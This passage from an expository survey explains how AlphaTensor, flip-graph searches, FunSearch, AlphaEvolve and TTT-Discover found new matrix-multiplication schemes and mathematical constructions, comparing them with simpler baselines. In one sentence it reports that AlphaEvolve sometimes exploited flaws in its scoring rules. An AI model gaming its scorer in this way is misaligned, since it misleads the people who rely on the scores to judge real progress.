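The researchers restricted the coefficients to −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which still left more than 10¹² possible moves in most cases of interest, compared with hundreds in chess or Go. AlphaTensor's network therefore samples moves for a tree search to examine. It also predicts how many more moves are needed. Because only the best game matters, the search uses the optimistic end of this prediction.

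Unlike self-play in Go, this game has no equally weak opponent to beat, and random subtractions almost never end in a cube of zeros. The researchers supplied early successes by working backwards. They added up random terms to produce a tensor and one way to decompose it. They made 5 million such examples and trained the network to imitate them while it also learned from its own games. Combining the two worked much better than either alone, even though the random tensors had different properties from the matrix multiplication tensors.

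These demonstrations did not come from humans, and they included no known matrix algorithm. According to DeepMind (2022), the program started without any knowledge of existing algorithms and rediscovered Strassen's. The researchers also added the program's own best games to the demonstrations during training.

AlphaTensor also changed the basis, describing the same multiplication in different coordinates. This changes the tensor's entries but not its rank, and a solution can be converted back into ordinary coordinates. AlphaTensor played in about 100,000 random bases at once and needed to succeed in only one. Using many bases made its games more varied and let it find algorithms whose coefficients fall outside the permitted set in ordinary coordinates.

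A single network learned to handle all matrix sizes up to 5×5, and training on many sizes gave better results than training on one. What the network learned transferred between sizes, and from random tensors to those that represent matrix multiplication. Relying on this transfer was safe because the exact check rejected wrong algorithms, so a technique that failed to transfer only wasted a game.

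### What AlphaTensor found

AlphaTensor's best-known result is a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's method applied twice. It works only modulo 2, an arithmetic with just the numbers 0 and 1, in which 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor reduced the count for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76, but it did not get below 49 for 4×4 matrices.

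AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 different 49-multiplication schemes for 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic. No symmetry, such as reordering the terms or changing the basis, turns one of these schemes into another. Until then, the only known scheme of this kind was Strassen's applied twice. Fawzi and colleagues also combined AlphaTensor's schemes to improve the records for more than 70 larger formats.

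The number of multiplications only partly determines an algorithm's speed, which also depends on additions and on how a chip moves data. In a separate experiment, the researchers added the measured running time to the score. AlphaTensor then found algorithms that, on the chip they were tuned for, ran faster than Strassen's algorithm applied twice, even though they used the same number of multiplications and more additions. Algorithms tuned for one kind of chip did less well on another.

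### Random walks without a neural network

The AlphaTensor paper appeared on 5 October 2022 and claimed that its method could search a much larger space than combinatorial search could. For 5×5 matrices modulo 2, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications from 98 to 96. *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z_2^{5×5}* (2022), by the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, followed within days. They started from AlphaTensor's scheme and reached 95 without a neural network. Starting from the schoolbook method, they also found a 47-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices that differs from AlphaTensor's.

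They explained their method in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022). It starts from an algorithm that is already correct and keeps rewriting it. When two terms share a factor, a flip replaces them with two others that have the same sum:

A ⊗ B ⊗ C + A ⊗ B′ ⊗ C′ = A ⊗ (B + B′) ⊗ C + A ⊗ B′ ⊗ (C′ − C)

A flip leaves the number of multiplications unchanged, but it may produce two terms that share two factors. A reduction then merges them, which saves a multiplication:

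A ⊗ B ⊗ C + A ⊗ B ⊗ C′ = A ⊗ B ⊗ (C + C′)

The flip graph is the network of all correct schemes, linked by these two operations. The program moves through it at random and applies a reduction whenever one is available. A hundred million steps take minutes and use almost no memory.

For 3×3 matrices, Kauers and Moosbauer found nearly 600,000 schemes exactly four steps from the schoolbook method, none of which could be reduced directly. Yet more than 95% of random walks of ten million steps got from 27 multiplications down to 23, though none reached 22. For larger matrices, the program collected 20,000 schemes at each level and used them as starting points for the next.

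| Matrices | Best before | AlphaTensor | Flip graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4, modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4 by 4×5, modulo 2 | 64 | 63 | 60 |
| 5×5 by 5×5, modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| 4×5 by 5×5, any arithmetic | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| 5×5 by 5×5, any arithmetic | 98 | 98 | 97 |

All but one of the flip-graph results for these formats came from walks that began at the schoolbook method. The exception was the scheme with 95 multiplications, which at the time required starting from AlphaTensor's scheme with 96. Walks from the schoolbook method got down only to 97, but walks from AlphaTensor's scheme reached 95 within seconds.

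Kauers and Moosbauer searched modulo 2 because terms share factors more often when there are fewer possible coefficients. They then tried to convert each scheme to ordinary arithmetic by extending it to arithmetic modulo 4, then modulo 8 and so on, and checking the result against the exact equations. This produced the 97-multiplication scheme for 5×5 matrices. For 4×4 matrices, the conversion failed at the first step, modulo 4, for all of their more than 100,000 schemes with 47 multiplications.

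AlphaTensor's game ends in a correct algorithm only if the remainder reaches zero. A walk through the flip graph, by contrast, stays within the set of correct algorithms because each operation preserves the sum. The program therefore only needs to track the number of multiplications, without testing correctness as it goes.

### AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications

In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and a scorer ranks them, found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, using complex coefficients (which involve the square root of −1). The previous best outside arithmetic modulo 2 was Strassen's 49.

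Whether AlphaEvolve was first is open to dispute. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) mention in a footnote to *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* that a similar result had been announced before. Older schemes need only 46 multiplications, but they assume that the entries commute (xy always equals yx).

The basic trick behind these schemes computes two products at a time. If x₁ and x₂ come from a row of A, and y₁ and y₂ from a column of B, then

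x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

The product x₁x₂ depends only on the row and y₁y₂ only on the column, so a program can compute each once and reuse x₁x₂ for every column and y₁y₂ for every row. For 4×4 matrices, this takes 48 products, of which 32 are mixed, 8 are for the rows and 8 are for the columns. Refinements reduce the total to 46.

Expanding the right-hand side gives y₂x₂, while the left-hand side has x₂y₂. These are equal for ordinary and complex numbers, but generally not for matrices. The trick fails when the entries are blocks, so a 46-multiplication scheme of this kind can help only at the last level of a recursion, where the entries are single numbers. AlphaEvolve's scheme always keeps the entries of A on the left, as Strassen's does, so it works at every level. It lowers the exponent from 2.807 to about 2.792. The older schemes use fewer multiplications for a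 single pair of 4×4 matrices of numbers.

Dumas and colleagues then found a change of basis that turns all the coefficients in AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme into fractions, showing that it did not need complex numbers. The scheme now works in any arithmetic that allows division by two. To show how unneeded imaginary numbers can arise, they used a change of basis to introduce them into Strassen's method. They also converted AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying 3×4 by 4×7 matrices, which had reduced the number of multiplications from 66 to 63, in the same way as the first. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) then presented an improved version of the 48-multiplication scheme.

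AlphaTensor could not have represented the 48-multiplication scheme in either form, because its designers allowed only whole-number coefficients. They had acknowledged that using a fixed set of coefficients might exclude efficient algorithms.

### The records in late 2026

Researchers have since refined the flip-graph method. One group added an operation that temporarily increases the number of terms, which lets a walk escape a dead end. Another restricted the search to symmetric schemes, of which there are far fewer. In *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F_2*, Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026) ran the walks on a graphics processor at more than a billion steps a second and reduced the number of terms for 7×7 matrices modulo 2 from 248 to 245.

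| Matrices | Schoolbook | Fewest known | Exponent | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 8 | 7 | 2.807 | By hand (Strassen, 1969) |
| 3×3 | 27 | 23 | 2.854 | By hand (Laderman, 1976) |
| 4×4, modulo 2 | 64 | 47 | 2.777 | AlphaTensor (2022) |
| 4×4, with fractions | 64 | 48 | 2.792 | AlphaEvolve, then a change of basis (2025) |
| 5×5 | 125 | 93 | 2.816 | Flip graphs with symmetry (2025) |
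| 7×7, modulo 2 | 343 | 245 | 2.827 | Flip graphs on a graphics processor (2026) |

Only the two 4×4 schemes have a lower exponent than Strassen's. The others save multiplications at their own size, but applying Strassen's method recursively would still take fewer multiplications for very large matrices.

The record for 3×3 matrices, 23 multiplications, has stood for half a century, and recent work partly explains why. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (Perminov, 2026) cites a 2026 proof that 23 is the minimum modulo 2. Any scheme with whole-number coefficients also works modulo 2, so it needs at least 23 multiplications too. A scheme that uses fractions with even denominators could still do better, although another recent result shows that at least 21 are needed.

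Perminov published 62,029 inequivalent schemes that use 23 multiplications, and earlier collections bring the known total to at least 78,634. He found more than half of his by ordinary numerical optimisation, gradually adjusting 23 terms until they approximated the target. He then converted the results to exact coefficients and checked them in exact arithmetic. The rest came from flip graphs.

This variety has some practical value, because schemes with the same number of multiplications can need different numbers of additions. Laderman's scheme took 98 additions as he wrote it, and later work reduced that to 62. Researchers who started from other 23-multiplication schemes have reached 55.

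### New strategies or new points in a known space

All these results use Strassen's strategy. He showed that extra additions can replace a multiplication, and that the saving compounds when the matrix entries are themselves blocks. By 1970 the mathematician Richard Brent had written down the equations that every such scheme must satisfy, which defined the whole search space. AlphaTensor, AlphaEvolve and the flip-graph programs found new solutions to those equations. In Boden's terms, they explored a conceptual space without changing its rules.

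The solutions were still new in that AlphaTensor found them without seeing any human algorithm. Its 47-multiplication scheme is a different method from Strassen's, not a more careful execution of it. A model trained to copy known methods for 4×4 matrices would have learned to apply Strassen's algorithm twice, the only 49-multiplication scheme available to copy.

The success of simpler searches suggests that most of the novelty came from how people formulated the problem and from exact arithmetic, and relatively little from what the neural network learned. Once people had described algorithms as sums of terms and chosen suitable operations for rewriting them, random steps matched or beat AlphaTensor in every format up to 5×5, with help from AlphaTensor's own scheme in one case. Perminov's work also supports this conclusion. An earlier project had used neural networks to collect 15,316 schemes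 for 3×3 matrices. He sorted schemes by a numerical fingerprint, and his searches independently reproduced every fingerprint in that collection and found tens of thousands of new ones.

The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaTensor. Kauers and Moosbauer knew that 47 multiplications were possible before they published a scheme of that length, and knowing that a target exists makes a long search easier to justify. Their method also relies on a human insight about which rewrites are useful. AlphaTensor was more general in one respect, since its designers could change the score to running time without changing the rest of the system.

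Medley and colleagues proved that, modulo 2, flips and the operation that adds a term connect every correct scheme to every other. Elementary algebra can therefore turn the schoolbook method into AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme. It can also produce Strassen's algorithm, which Kauers and Moosbauer found only eight steps from the schoolbook method. If a solution reachable this way couldn't count as a new strategy, Strassen's seven products wouldn't count either. His larger contribution was to discover that eight multiplications were not the minimum and that the saving grows with the size of the matrix.

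Other human ideas have gone much further in theory. By 2022, mathematicians working on very large matrices had brought the exponent below 2.372, compared with 2.777 for AlphaTensor's best scheme. Those methods have no practical use, but they show how much cannot be found by a search that improves one small, fixed size at a time.

AlphaTensor came closest to a general method on a smaller problem, multiplying a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. It found short schemes for sizes 3 to 6. Fawzi and colleagues noticed a pattern in them, extended it to every size n and proved it works. The resulting algorithm uses (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, about half as many as the previous method for large n.

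## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: language models that write programs for a scorer

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, use a language model to generate candidates. The model has been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code before the search begins, whereas AlphaTensor's network started from random weights and the flip-graph programs had no network. It can draw on ideas such as hexagonal grids and numerical methods that tend to work, and its edits usually leave a program that still runs, which random edits rarely do.

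This makes each guess more likely to be worth scoring but novelty harder to judge. AlphaGo Zero could not have copied a human game because it never saw one. An idea in a language model's construction may come from a paper in its training data, and the score does not depend on whether the idea is original.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues presented FunSearch in *Nature* in December 2023. Its best-known result concerns the cap set problem, which is easiest to explain with the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all alike or all different. The problem is to find the largest number of cards that can lie on the table without any three forming a set.

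In the real game, which has 81 cards, the largest collection that contains no set has 20 cards. With eight features there are 3⁸ = 6,561 cards, and nobody knows the maximum. The largest known collection had 496 cards until FunSearch found one with 512. Any two cards determine the third card that would complete a set, so a computer can check the result exactly and quickly by going through all 130,816 pairs and confirming that the third card is never in the collection.

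For FunSearch, people wrote a program that adds cards one at a time in order of priority and skips any card that would complete a set. The language model wrote only the short function that assigns the priorities, and FunSearch scored each function by the size of the finished collection.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains why searching through programs can help. Suppose the task is to link 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming closed loops of three or four lines. There are 1,225 possible lines, and a search that adds or removes one at a time tends to get stuck in irregular networks that no single change improves. The best network is highly regular and can be described by a short program, whereas most of the irregular ones cannot. Searching through short programs therefore favours regular objects, but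 calling a language model takes far more computation than adding a line.

### AlphaEvolve's loop

FunSearch could change one Python function of up to about 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small model. AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, counts four mathematical problems on which FunSearch succeeded and thirteen on which AlphaEvolve did.

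The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes an evaluation function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. The user can also include background material, such as equations or research papers.

AlphaEvolve stores earlier programs and their scores in a database. In each round, it draws one program to improve and a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores and the problem description. The language model writes a change as a passage to find in the code and a passage to replace it with. AlphaEvolve applies the change, runs the evaluation function on the new program and stores the result in the database. To save time, it can first try programs on small, easy tests and drop those that do badly.

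If the database always returned the program with the highest score, programs derived from one early success would soon fill every prompt. To prevent this, AlphaEvolve borrows two techniques from older evolutionary methods. It keeps the best program of each type, even if another type scores higher, and it divides the programs into separate populations, called islands. It also uses two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly generates many ideas, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplies better ones.

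For most mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a construction, which Georgiev and colleagues call "search mode". Each program receives the best construction found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it, and is scored on the quality of what it returns. One slow call to the language model can then lead to millions of fast attempts. Programs that make large changes tend to score best at the start of a run, and those that make fine adjustments tend to score best near the end. In "generalizer mode", AlphaEvolve has to write a single program that gives a good construction for every size of the problem.

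The run that found the 48-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices started from a standard numerical optimiser. Over 15 successful changes, the language model switched to a related optimiser, added random noise, and added a penalty that pushed coefficients towards whole and half numbers. Machine-learning researchers would recognise nearly all of these techniques, but the combination that worked on this problem was new.

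### What each part of the loop adds

Novikov and colleagues switched off parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to see how much each contributed. In the version without evolution, the language model received the same starting program in every round. Another version omitted problem-specific background from the prompt. On matrix multiplication, they also tried using only a small model, allowing changes to one function instead of the whole file, and stopping the model from rewriting its own instructions.

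The full system did best in every comparison. Removing evolution or background information also made results worse on the kissing number problem, the other task Novikov and colleagues used. They ran each version three times and published curves but no table of figures, so the comparison shows the direction of each effect more clearly than its size.

An ablation by outsiders gives a more mixed result. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same kind and tests simpler versions of it on packing circles into a square. With 32 circles, the full system beat AlphaEvolve's reported score, as did a version that could combine ideas from earlier programs but lacked another of the full system's features. A basic form of evolution and a version with no evolution did not beat that score. With 26 circles, the basic form matched the full system's result but needed more than twice as many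 evaluations.

A better language model helps, but less on easy problems. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per word of input and a thirtieth as much per word of output. On a fairly simple inequality, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Mixing in a cheap model sometimes gave better results than using only expensive ones, perhaps because it made the suggestions more varied.

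### Results on about 50 open problems

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases, improved on it in about 20%, and fell short in about 5%. Many of the known constructions are probably already optimal, so a match was often the best possible outcome. Two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested most of the problems on which it made discoveries and advised on how to set them up.

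One improvement was on the kissing number problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. On a flat table, six coins fit around a seventh. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In 11 dimensions the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. The exact answer in 11 dimensions is unknown, but mathematicians have proved that it is at most 868.

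The scorer for this problem measured how far each pair of overlapping spheres overlapped and added up the results. A total of zero means a valid arrangement, and a smaller total means a nearer miss, so the score gave AlphaEvolve a measure of progress even when attempts failed. Rounding errors usually keep the computed total slightly above zero, but a total below about 10⁻²⁰ was small enough to prove mathematically that an exact arrangement existed nearby.

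The improvement on Paul Erdős's minimum overlap problem was much smaller. The task is to divide the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of n. Each difference k has a count, which is the number of pairs with one number from each group that differ by exactly k. The aim is to make the largest count as small as possible. A random division gives a largest count of about 0.5n. Careful constructions had reduced this to 0.380927n, and AlphaEvolve reduced it to 0.380924n.

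Mathematicians have proved that the true value is at least 0.379005, so AlphaEvolve closed about 0.15% of the remaining gap between the lower and upper bounds. The improvement is real, because any valid construction proves an upper bound. But counting new records without considering the size of each improvement can overstate progress.

### 67 problems and the effect of hints

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues later extended this work to 67 problems and also reported the failures. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. The researchers concede that experts using traditional methods could probably have made some of the same improvements. They see AlphaEvolve's main advantage as the number of problems it can work on without an expert supervising each one.

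Hints from experts often improved AlphaEvolve's results substantially. One problem asks for a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. For example, the set {0, 1, 4, 6} gives every difference from 1 to 6. A set is usually scored by squaring its size and dividing by n, with lower scores being better. This one scores 16/6, or about 2.667. The record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers that covers every difference up to 6,166. AlphaEvolve could not beat this without help, but it reached 2.6390 when the researchers gave it code for a known construction called a Singer difference set.

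On another problem, AlphaEvolve did better once researchers told it what was achievable. A Nikodym set in a finite plane of q² points must contain, for every point in the plane, all the other points on some line through that point. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible, and for certain values of q, mathematicians knew how to leave out about q^1.5. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q. After the researchers told it that q^1.5 was achievable, but not how, it eventually found several ways to do it. For q near 10,000, ignoring constant factors, this is an increase from about 90,000 points left out to about a million.

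Nobody could have given this second hint for an open problem, because nobody would have known it was true. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its users were experts in the problem, and that it tends to make the most of the advice it receives while keeping the gist.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, suggests that counting only a few hours of setup can understate the human effort. It reports that experts spent many months refining their goals and finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. Scoring rules need this attention partly because AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited flaws in them.

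AlphaEvolve was weaker at finding general methods than at improving single cases. In one problem, the aim is to slide n thin triangles, each pointing in a different direction, over one another until they cover as little area as possible. For given values of n, AlphaEvolve beat a published construction by the mathematician Uri Keich within 5 to 10 rounds of evolution. In generalizer mode, its own formulas did worse than Keich's for large n. It produced comparable programs only after the researchers pointed it to his construction, and these programs also worked for values of n that his formula did not cover.

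Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that people could have found themselves, given enough time to search for the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

### From a construction to a general proof

Sometimes the output did lead to a general result. A finite field Kakeya set lives in a space with p points along each axis, where p is a prime number, and contains a complete line in every direction. The aim is to use as few points as possible. For three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction that works for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It has

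p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points in the space.

A score on many primes cannot prove that a formula works for every prime. The researchers gave the construction to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which found the formula for its size and a proof. AlphaProof, another Google system, then translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Lean was used only to check the finished proof, whereas AlphaEvolve's scorer had guided the search for the construction.

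The first two terms of the formula match the best earlier construction, so only the smaller terms are improved. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction was almost the same as one in an existing paper, which the researchers had not given it. They regard this as a good example of finding deep structure, but the idea may have been in the language model's training data. The four-dimensional proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

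For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve proposed a complicated construction that Deep Think struggled to analyse, but it gave the researchers a useful starting point. They simplified it by hand and added ideas from probability to produce a general argument, which gave a better construction than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous record. Tao wrote a separate paper on the result.

### Better constructions by hand

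AlphaEvolve's record for sums and differences of sets lasted days or weeks. The set {0, 1, 3} has six different sums, counting a number added to itself, and seven different differences. The problem is how much faster the number of differences can grow than the number of sums, measured by an exponent θ. Mathematicians knew that θ was at least 1.14465 and at most 4/3. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound to 1.1584 with a set of 54,265 integers.

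Later the same month, Gerbicz (2025), in *Sums and differences of sets (improvement over AlphaEvolve)*, raised it to 1.173050. His set has more than 10^43,546 elements, too many for any computer to list, so a scorer that counts sums and differences one by one could not have evaluated it. Gerbicz instead described the set by a rule and used formulas to count its sums and differences. Zheng (2025), in *Sums and differences of sets*, then studied what happens as such sets grow without limit and reached 1.173077.

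A formula can also settle a question that searching through finite examples can only approach. *Settling the Optimal Exponent Relating Sumsets and Difference Sets* (2026) considers a related exponent, which mathematicians knew could not exceed 2. For every even number K, it gives an explicit set whose exponent is greater than 2K/(K + 3). This lower bound is 0.8 for K = 2 and about 1.94 for K = 100, and it approaches 2 as K grows, so the best possible value is exactly 2.

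### Ordinary solvers and simple sampling

Other researchers have matched or beaten several of AlphaEvolve's results with much simpler methods. One of its test problems is to place 32 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, wrote the problem down as a list of constraints. Each circle has a centre (x, y) and a radius r, must lie inside the square, and must satisfy

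(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)²

for every other circle. They gave this to general-purpose optimisation software without adding any method of their own for packing circles. It found an arrangement with a sum of 2.93957, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.93794.

The programs that evolve on such problems often call a standard optimiser. Berthold and colleagues note that OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, arrived at SLSQP, a well-known optimisation routine. *EvoX* (2026), which describes another evolutionary system, reports that its best circle packing starts from a hexagonal arrangement and refines it with the same routine. Finding this method automatically saves effort, but engineers were using it long before these systems existed.

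Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, asked whether evolution was necessary. Their simplest method samples programs independently from a language model and keeps the best one. A slightly more complex method works in rounds and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores. The budget for each method was $20 per problem.

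| Problem | Better is | AlphaEvolve | Independent samples | Samples in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Points that avoid small triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
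| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Sums and differences | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 438 | 438 |

Sampling in rounds matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four of the nine problems. It was far behind on the kissing number, where a good answer has to build on earlier constructions. The comparison is slightly uneven. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert advice, but it used Gemini 2.0, while the simple methods used the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro.

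The way people posed a problem could matter more than the search method. On the uncertainty inequality from Fourier analysis, AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem so programs could search a larger class of functions. Every method they tried then reached 0.3482, an improvement nearly 20 times as large. The prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve, another evolutionary system, found its best circle packing in all three runs with a prompt full of expert tips, but in only one of three with a plain description.

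These results weaken the case for elaborate evolution more than the case for search. All the methods in the table depend on an automatic scorer to pick the good programs. AlphaEvolve's results have also held up on some problems. For example, Georgiev and colleagues report that researcher Damek Davis tried a wide range of optimisation methods on the first autocorrelation inequality and could not improve on AlphaEvolve's answer.

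Researchers have begun to combine the two approaches. *HeurEvo* (2026) has language models write programs that use mathematical solvers, then refines the results with an evolutionary system called AdaEvolve. On 14 packing and distance problems, this did better than AdaEvolve alone on 11 and worse on two. One of the gains, for packing 16 hexagons, was less than 0.0000002.

### Training the model during the search

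AlphaEvolve includes good programs in later prompts but doesn't update its language model's parameters, so the model has to be shown a successful idea again every time. TTT-Discover, the method in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026), continues to train a language model while it works on a single problem, rewarding it for its own best attempts.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which is the wrong target when only the best attempt counts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead maximise

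J = log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the reward for an attempt, E is the average over attempts, and β sets how strongly the best attempts dominate. Suppose one version of the model always scores 0.5, while another scores 1 in a tenth of attempts and 0 in the rest. The steady version has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.1. With β = 10, however, J is 5 for the steady version and about 7.7 for the erratic one, so training favours the erratic one.

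TTT-Discover uses a rule much like AlphaZero's to choose which earlier solution to build on, but it values each solution by the best result that has come from it instead of the average. It uses the best result because the goal is to find one record-breaking solution, however many attempts fail.

Each TTT-Discover run uses an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to generate 512 attempts in each of 50 training steps, and costs about $500. On the minimum overlap problem, TTT-Discover lowered the bound from AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 to 0.380876, an improvement about 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. It also wrote a program for one type of graphics processor that ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. On a past programming contest, it scored 567,062 points, slightly more than the best human's 566,997.

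This is nearly the opposite of easy-to-hard transfer, because the model practises on the hard problem itself and doesn't need to be good at other problems afterwards. The method still needs partial successes to learn from, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues used it only on problems with continuous scores.

### An idea or 50,000 tuned numbers

The second autocorrelation inequality in the table is a good case for asking what a winning program contains. Take a function f that is never negative, and combine it with itself by an operation called convolution to get a new function g. If f is a block of width 1 and height 1, then g is a triangle with a base of 2 and a height of 1. The problem asks how closely g can resemble a flat-topped box, as measured by

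∫g² / (∫g × max g)

A perfect box would score 1. For the triangle, ∫g² is 2/3 and both ∫g and the maximum are 1, so the score is about 0.667.

Before AlphaEvolve, the best score was 0.88922, from a function made of flat steps. AlphaEvolve improved it to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Two mathematicians, Boyer and Li, then independently reached 0.901564 with gradient-based methods, which repeatedly adjust every step in the direction that raises the score. When Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it also began using gradient-based methods after a few hours, then added further tricks and reached 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps.

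The result is a list of 50,000 heights with no visible pattern. It is a valid construction and a large improvement, but a mathematician would struggle to learn from it why such functions exist. Georgiev and colleagues expect that more steps would raise the score further. The program's main idea is to follow the gradient, a standard textbook method, so AlphaEvolve's contribution here was mostly well-tuned numbers.

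A formula that AlphaEvolve wrote for Google's data centres is very different. Google has to decide which machine should run each new job. A bad choice can use up a machine's memory while leaving processors idle, so that it cannot accept another job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processors that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's formula gives each machine the score

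−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and favours the machine with the highest score.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. On a machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free, c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 8 processors and 10 GB free, c is 0.25 and m is 0.8, so the score is about −4.6. The second machine ranks lower, and placing the job there would leave 6 processors with only 2 GB between them. The sum of the two ratios is smallest when c and m are equal, so the formula favors machines where the job would take similar fractions of the free processors and free memory.

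An engineer can read and reuse that idea, which has no tuned constants. It is also fairly modest, since Google's engineers had already identified unbalanced machines as the problem, and AlphaEvolve started from the formula they were using.

### Applications in 2025 and 2026

Novikov and colleagues report that this formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Before deploying it, they tested it in a simulator on data that AlphaEvolve had not used. The simulator's score is a proxy, so the later measurements in real data centres are important evidence, although Google made them itself. AlphaEvolve also found a 23% speedup for a calculation used to train Gemini, which cut total training time by 1%.

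In May 2026, Google DeepMind published a longer list of applications in *AlphaEvolve* (2026). It claims 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants, and quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs. It also says that a neural network found workable solutions to a problem in running electricity grids in more than 88% of cases, up from 14%. Among customers, it says that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models and that FM Logistic improved its delivery routes by 10.4%.

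The post gives few details about how these gains were measured or about failed attempts. Its description of chip design is also hard to assess. Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, calls one circuit that AlphaEvolve proposed "counterintuitive yet efficient". The circuit change in the 2025 paper was much simpler. It removed some unnecessary bits, and Google's existing design software independently found the same saving at a later stage.

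*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to speed up calculations on encrypted data. In the workflow it describes, a programmer still has to supply expert instructions, example code and the evaluator.

When Davis wrote his notes on AlphaEvolve, nobody outside Google could use or study it. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for Google Cloud customers that December, and Google made the system generally available in July 2026. Outside researchers can now compare it with solvers and simple sampling on the same problems and with the same budgets.

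## Machine-checked mathematics: from AlphaProof to the Riemann hypothesis

AlphaEvolve's scorers give each attempt a number, which shows how far a failed attempt fell short. A proof is either valid or invalid, and for most of history another mathematician had to read it to find out which. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, automates that check. In 2026, mathematicians and AI companies used Lean on proofs of problems as famous as the Riemann hypothesis.

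AlphaProof, the earliest of these systems, used Lean at every step of its search for proofs. In the later cases, Lean mostly confirmed arguments that language models had found by other means.

### How Lean checks a proof

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no way of stacking spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and would say only that they were 99% sure of it, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales decided to have a machine check the proof, a project he announced in January 2003 and finished in August 2014.

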